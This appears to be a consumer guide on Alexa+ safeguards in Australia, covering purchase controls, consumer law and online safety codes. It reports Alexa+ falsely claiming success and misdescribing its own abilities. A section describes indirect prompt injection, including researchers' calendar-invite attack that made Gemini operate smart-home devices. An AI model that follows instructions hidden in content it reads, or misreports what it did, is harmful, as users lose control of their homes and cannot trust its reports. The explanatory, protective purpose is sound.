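Customers can set a four-digit code that Alexa asks for before each purchase, according to Amazon's *Require a Voice Code for Purchases with Alexa*, but a child can learn the code by hearing a parent use it. Customers can also limit orders to voices Alexa recognises. This setting doesn't cover Kindle books, Audible, Prime Video or Alexa skills, which are add-on apps, according to Amazon's *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa*. The joke sounds were a skill, so the setting would not have blocked the order. Tom's Guide recommends that parents of young children turn off voice purchasing.

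These controls may not cover restaurant bookings, which are usually free to make. The restaurant or booking service emails a confirmation, which is the best place to catch a wrong date. According to Amazon's *How Third-Party Services Work with Alexa+*, customers who need help with a purchase from another company must contact that company, not Amazon.

### Wrong actions in the home

Alexa+ can choose the wrong device, mistake a command for conversation, or report success when nothing has happened. In July 2025, it told Del Rey that Spotify was playing when the room was silent. An Amazon spokesperson suggested changing the default speaker in the Alexa app, but Del Rey gave up after trying for about ten minutes. The same fault could do more harm by leaving a heater on or a door unlocked.

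Amazon's launch statement doesn't mention a confirmation step for home devices. Having to confirm every time you turn on a lamp would be annoying, but Amazon also advertises actions that nobody requests at the time, such as cooling the house before people get home. If Alexa+ gets one of those wrong, there may be nobody home to notice. It is safer not to connect anything that would be dangerous unattended, and to check the front door by hand even if a Routine locks it every night.

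### False or harmful advice

Alexa+ sometimes gives wrong answers confidently, as it did about the depth of an Austrian lake. The original Alexa made a more dangerous mistake in December 2021, when a ten-year-old asked it for a challenge and it read out one from the web that involved touching a live power plug. According to XDA Developers' *Amazon Alexa's web search results*, Alexa uses web results when it has no answer of its own. Alexa+ also looks things up before it answers, so a bad page could still lead it to give a harmful answer, though an LLM is more likely to recognise a dangerous suggestion.

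An assistant can also say something inappropriate without being asked for advice. A four-year-old girl in Texas was telling Alexa a story about a princess when it interrupted to ask what the girl was wearing, according to WBBJ's *Mom says Amazon Alexa device asked 4-year-old girl what she was wearing* (2026). When she said a skirt, it asked to see it. Amazon said that a feature had misfired and that no person was involved, NDTV reported. Whether the device was running Alexa+ is unconfirmed.

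Amazon also said its child safeguards had worked, according to The Daily Dot's *I flipped out*, but they worked too late. Alexa asked to see the skirt before saying the experience "isn't quite ready for kids yet", according to screenshots described in IBTimes UK's *Texas Mom Ditches All Her Alexa Devices*. It later told the mother that it couldn't see anything. That may be true, but Alexa+ has described buttons that don't exist, so its description of its own abilities is poor evidence.

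Amazon's automatic checks on what its models receive and produce are the main safeguard against harmful answers. They can't catch every error, so people should check anything about medicine or electricity with a better source.

### Instructions hidden in what it reads

Alexa+ can read school newsletters, emails and web pages. An LLM receives both this material and the user's requests as text, so it can mistake a sentence in an email for an instruction from the user. Security researchers use the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks that exploit this weakness.

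No such attack on Alexa+ appears to be public. But in August 2025, Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair showed that instructions hidden in a calendar invitation could make Google's Gemini, a close rival, open shutters and turn on a boiler in a smart home. They had warned Google beforehand, and the company added defences, including more requests for confirmation.

Confirmation works better against this attack than against a child with a shopping list, because users have good reason to be suspicious when asked to confirm something they never requested. It doesn't help if the assistant acts without asking, and Amazon hasn't explained which actions Alexa+ can take based on text it has read. Until Amazon does, that uncertainty is another reason to forward single emails instead of linking a whole inbox.

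Australia's security standards for smart devices cover home assistants, according to the Department of Home Affairs. But they deal with basics such as passwords and security updates, which don't stop an assistant from misreading an email.

### Which safeguards are on by default?

Amazon's Australian launch statement confirms only the first safeguard in the table. The entries on the other purchase controls and Amazon Kids are based on American help pages, so Australians should check the settings in their own app.

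| Safeguard | On by default in Australia? | What it fails to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation before an order | Yes, according to Amazon | A child or a distracted adult saying yes |
| Four-digit voice code | Probably not | Someone who has overheard the code |
| Orders from recognised voices only | Probably not | Digital purchases and skills |
| Voice purchasing turned off | Probably not | Mistakes that don't involve buying |
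| Amazon Kids | No, a parent turns it on | Mistakes when a child uses an adult's device |
| Return to the original Alexa | No, the customer chooses it | The original's own mistakes |

The setting for recognised voices depends on Voice ID, so customers who choose "Don't save recordings" lose this purchase control as well, though they can still use the code.

Amazon Kids does more than the other controls. When turned on, it blocks voice shopping and songs with explicit lyrics by default, according to Amazon's *Discover entertainment and education parents can trust with Alexa*.

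Going back to the original Alexa avoids errors that come from LLMs, such as invented answers, but it doesn't prevent every mistake, as the dollhouse and power plug incidents show.

### What does consumer law add?

The Australian Consumer Law sets minimum standards, called consumer guarantees, and bans misleading conduct. Both apply to AI products, and Australian Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2025) found them generally well suited to such products. How much they help Alexa+ users depends partly on how those users get the assistant.

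| Access to Alexa+ | Do the consumer guarantees apply? | Likely remedy for a serious fault |
|---|---|---|
| Free Early Access | Arguably | No fee to refund, but possibly compensation for a loss |
| Included with Prime | Probably, as part of a paid service | Unclear, because Alexa+ has no separate price within Prime |
| AU$29.99 a month | Yes | A fix, or cancellation and a refund |

The ban on misleading conduct covers all three, because it doesn't depend on whether the customer paid. A company can also break it without meaning to. Someone who bought an Echo Show because Amazon's launch statement presented Ring parcel checks as available would have a reasonable complaint if the feature didn't work. A shopper might also have one if Alexa+ quoted them less than the real price.

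A single wrong answer probably wouldn't breach the guarantees, because companies must provide services with due care and skill, and a service provided with care can still make mistakes. A customer would have a much stronger case if the assistant couldn't control the lights for a month.

It is not entirely clear which guarantees apply to Alexa+. Goods must be of acceptable quality and match their description, while services must be provided with due care and skill. An Echo is clearly a good, but Alexa+ is software that runs mostly in Amazon's data centres. The Treasury review found that such uncertainty makes the law harder to apply, and suggested amending the definition of goods. It also noted that the government was considering penalties to make the guarantees more effective.

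### What if it orders the wrong thing?

Suppose someone tells Alexa+ they are running low on dishwashing liquid. It offers a product and a price, they say yes while cooking, and a bottle of dishwasher rinse aid arrives two days later.

1. **At the confirmation:** They could have stopped the order by saying no. It helps to listen for the product, size and price, or to look at the screen on an Echo Show.
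2. **Before delivery:** They can check their Amazon orders and try to cancel. It is worth doing this soon after any voice order.
3. **After delivery:** They can request a return through Amazon. If another company sold the item through Amazon's site, that seller is usually responsible under the guarantees.
4. **If Amazon or the seller refuses:** They can complain to their state or territory consumer protection agency, then go to a small claims tribunal. The ACCC accepts reports but doesn't settle individual disputes.

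If a user wants dishwashing liquid but receives rinse aid, their legal position depends on what Alexa+ said. If it offered "rinse aid" and they agreed, the law probably treats this as a change of mind, and they have to rely on the returns policy. If it offered "dishwashing liquid", the product doesn't match its description, and they have a right to a remedy whatever the returns policy says.

The Alexa history may show which it was. Customers who chose "Don't save recordings" should take a screenshot promptly, before Amazon deletes the transcript.

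### Do the online safety codes cover Alexa+?

The eSafety Commissioner's guide to Alexa doesn't mention Alexa+ or explain what protects users when the assistant makes a mistake. It lists "online relationships", gaming and in-app purchasing among Alexa's uses, and links to Amazon's instructions for setting up Amazon Kids.

New codes for generative AI services took effect on 9 March 2026, according to MLex's *Australia introduces age checks for AI-companion chatbots, porn sites* (2026). Industry associations wrote the codes, and eSafety enforces them. The codes are meant to protect people under 18 from pornography, high-impact violence, and material that encourages self-harm or disordered eating. A company that breaches a direction to comply faces a penalty of up to AU$49.5 million, according to eSafety's *Age-Restricted Material Codes* (2026).

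The codes have rules for "AI companion chatbot features", which sounds a little like Alexa+. Amazon compares talking to the assistant to "chatting to a neighbour or friend", and says it remembers people's preferences and consoles them when their team loses. But a feature has to meet three conditions in eSafety's *Consolidated Industry Codes of Practice for the Online Industry* (2025):

- It is part of a social media service or a "relevant electronic service", such as a messaging app.
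- It can generate restricted material, and its controls don't make that risk "immaterial".
- Its design simulates a personal relationship, meaning a friendship or an intimate partnership.

Alexa+ probably doesn't count as a companion. The definition excludes assistants that focus on productivity, and although Alexa+ has a friendly manner, people mostly use it to get things done. It also isn't mainly a messaging service.

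eSafety's *Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code (Class 1C and Class 2 Material)* (2025) can apply to an assistant whether or not it is friendly. It covers websites, apps and generative AI services that don't fall under the social media or messaging codes. It is the code most likely to apply to Alexa+, and its duties depend on what the service can generate.

| Can Alexa+ generate restricted material? | Risk that children will generate or encounter it | Main duty |
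|---|---|---|
| Yes, the controls are too weak | High | Check ages and keep children out |
| Yes, the controls are too weak | Moderate | Check ages, or block the material and keep testing |
| Very unlikely | Depends on Amazon's assessment | Assess the risk of children finding pornography or self-harm material, then act on the result |

Amazon doesn't appear to have published its assessment. It would presumably argue for the last row, but banning the material in its terms of use wouldn't be enough. eSafety's *Online Safety Codes and Standards Regulatory Guidance* (2025) accepts a risk as immaterial only when such material is very unlikely to appear, and warns that people can often get around the safeguards of general-purpose services.

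The codes have two gaps that matter to families. eSafety pursues systemic failures, so one incident like the Texas conversation is unlikely to bring a penalty. The codes also focus on harmful material rather than attachment, so a child could confide in Alexa+ every night without Amazon breaching them. A wider law might cover this. The government has promised a "digital duty of care" that would require platforms to work to prevent online harm (Australian Treasury, 2025).

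### Could children become too attached to it?

There is good reason to think some could. eSafety reports that 20% of children who had ever used an AI companion or assistant used one at least daily. It also cites a 2025 American report in which 42% of young people said they talked to chatbots about their feelings, and the same share said the chatbot felt human. These figures aren't about smart speakers, but Alexa+ shares some qualities with chatbots. It responds patiently, it remembers what children tell it, and they can talk to it before they can read.

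The counter-argument is that an Echo in the family room is very different from a companion app on a teenager's phone. Parents can hear the conversation, and siblings interrupt it. Amazon's Panos Panay told Del Rey that Alexa+ had become "part of the kitchen conversation" at home, where the family used it to settle debates without anyone picking up a phone. eSafety's *Equipment Online Safety Code (Class 1C and Class 2 Material)* (2025) similarly distinguishes shared smart home devices from portable ones, which people are more likely to use in private.

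In the Texas case, the conversation went wrong even though it took place on a shared household device. But the mother was cooking dinner at the time and could step in.

The counter-argument is convincing for a speaker in the kitchen, but much weaker for an Echo in a child's bedroom or for the Alexa app, where a conversation that began in the kitchen can continue in private. It also doesn't apply to adults who live alone, because nobody is there to overhear them.

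Parents can keep the Echo in a shared room and turn on Amazon Kids for younger children. In the United States, family profiles in the Amazon Kids app cover ages 2 to 12, according to ConnectSafely's *Amazon Upgrades Alexa with AI, and a New Echo for Kids*. If the Australian version has the same limit, 13- to 17-year-olds would get the adult assistant, even though they are still children under the online safety codes.
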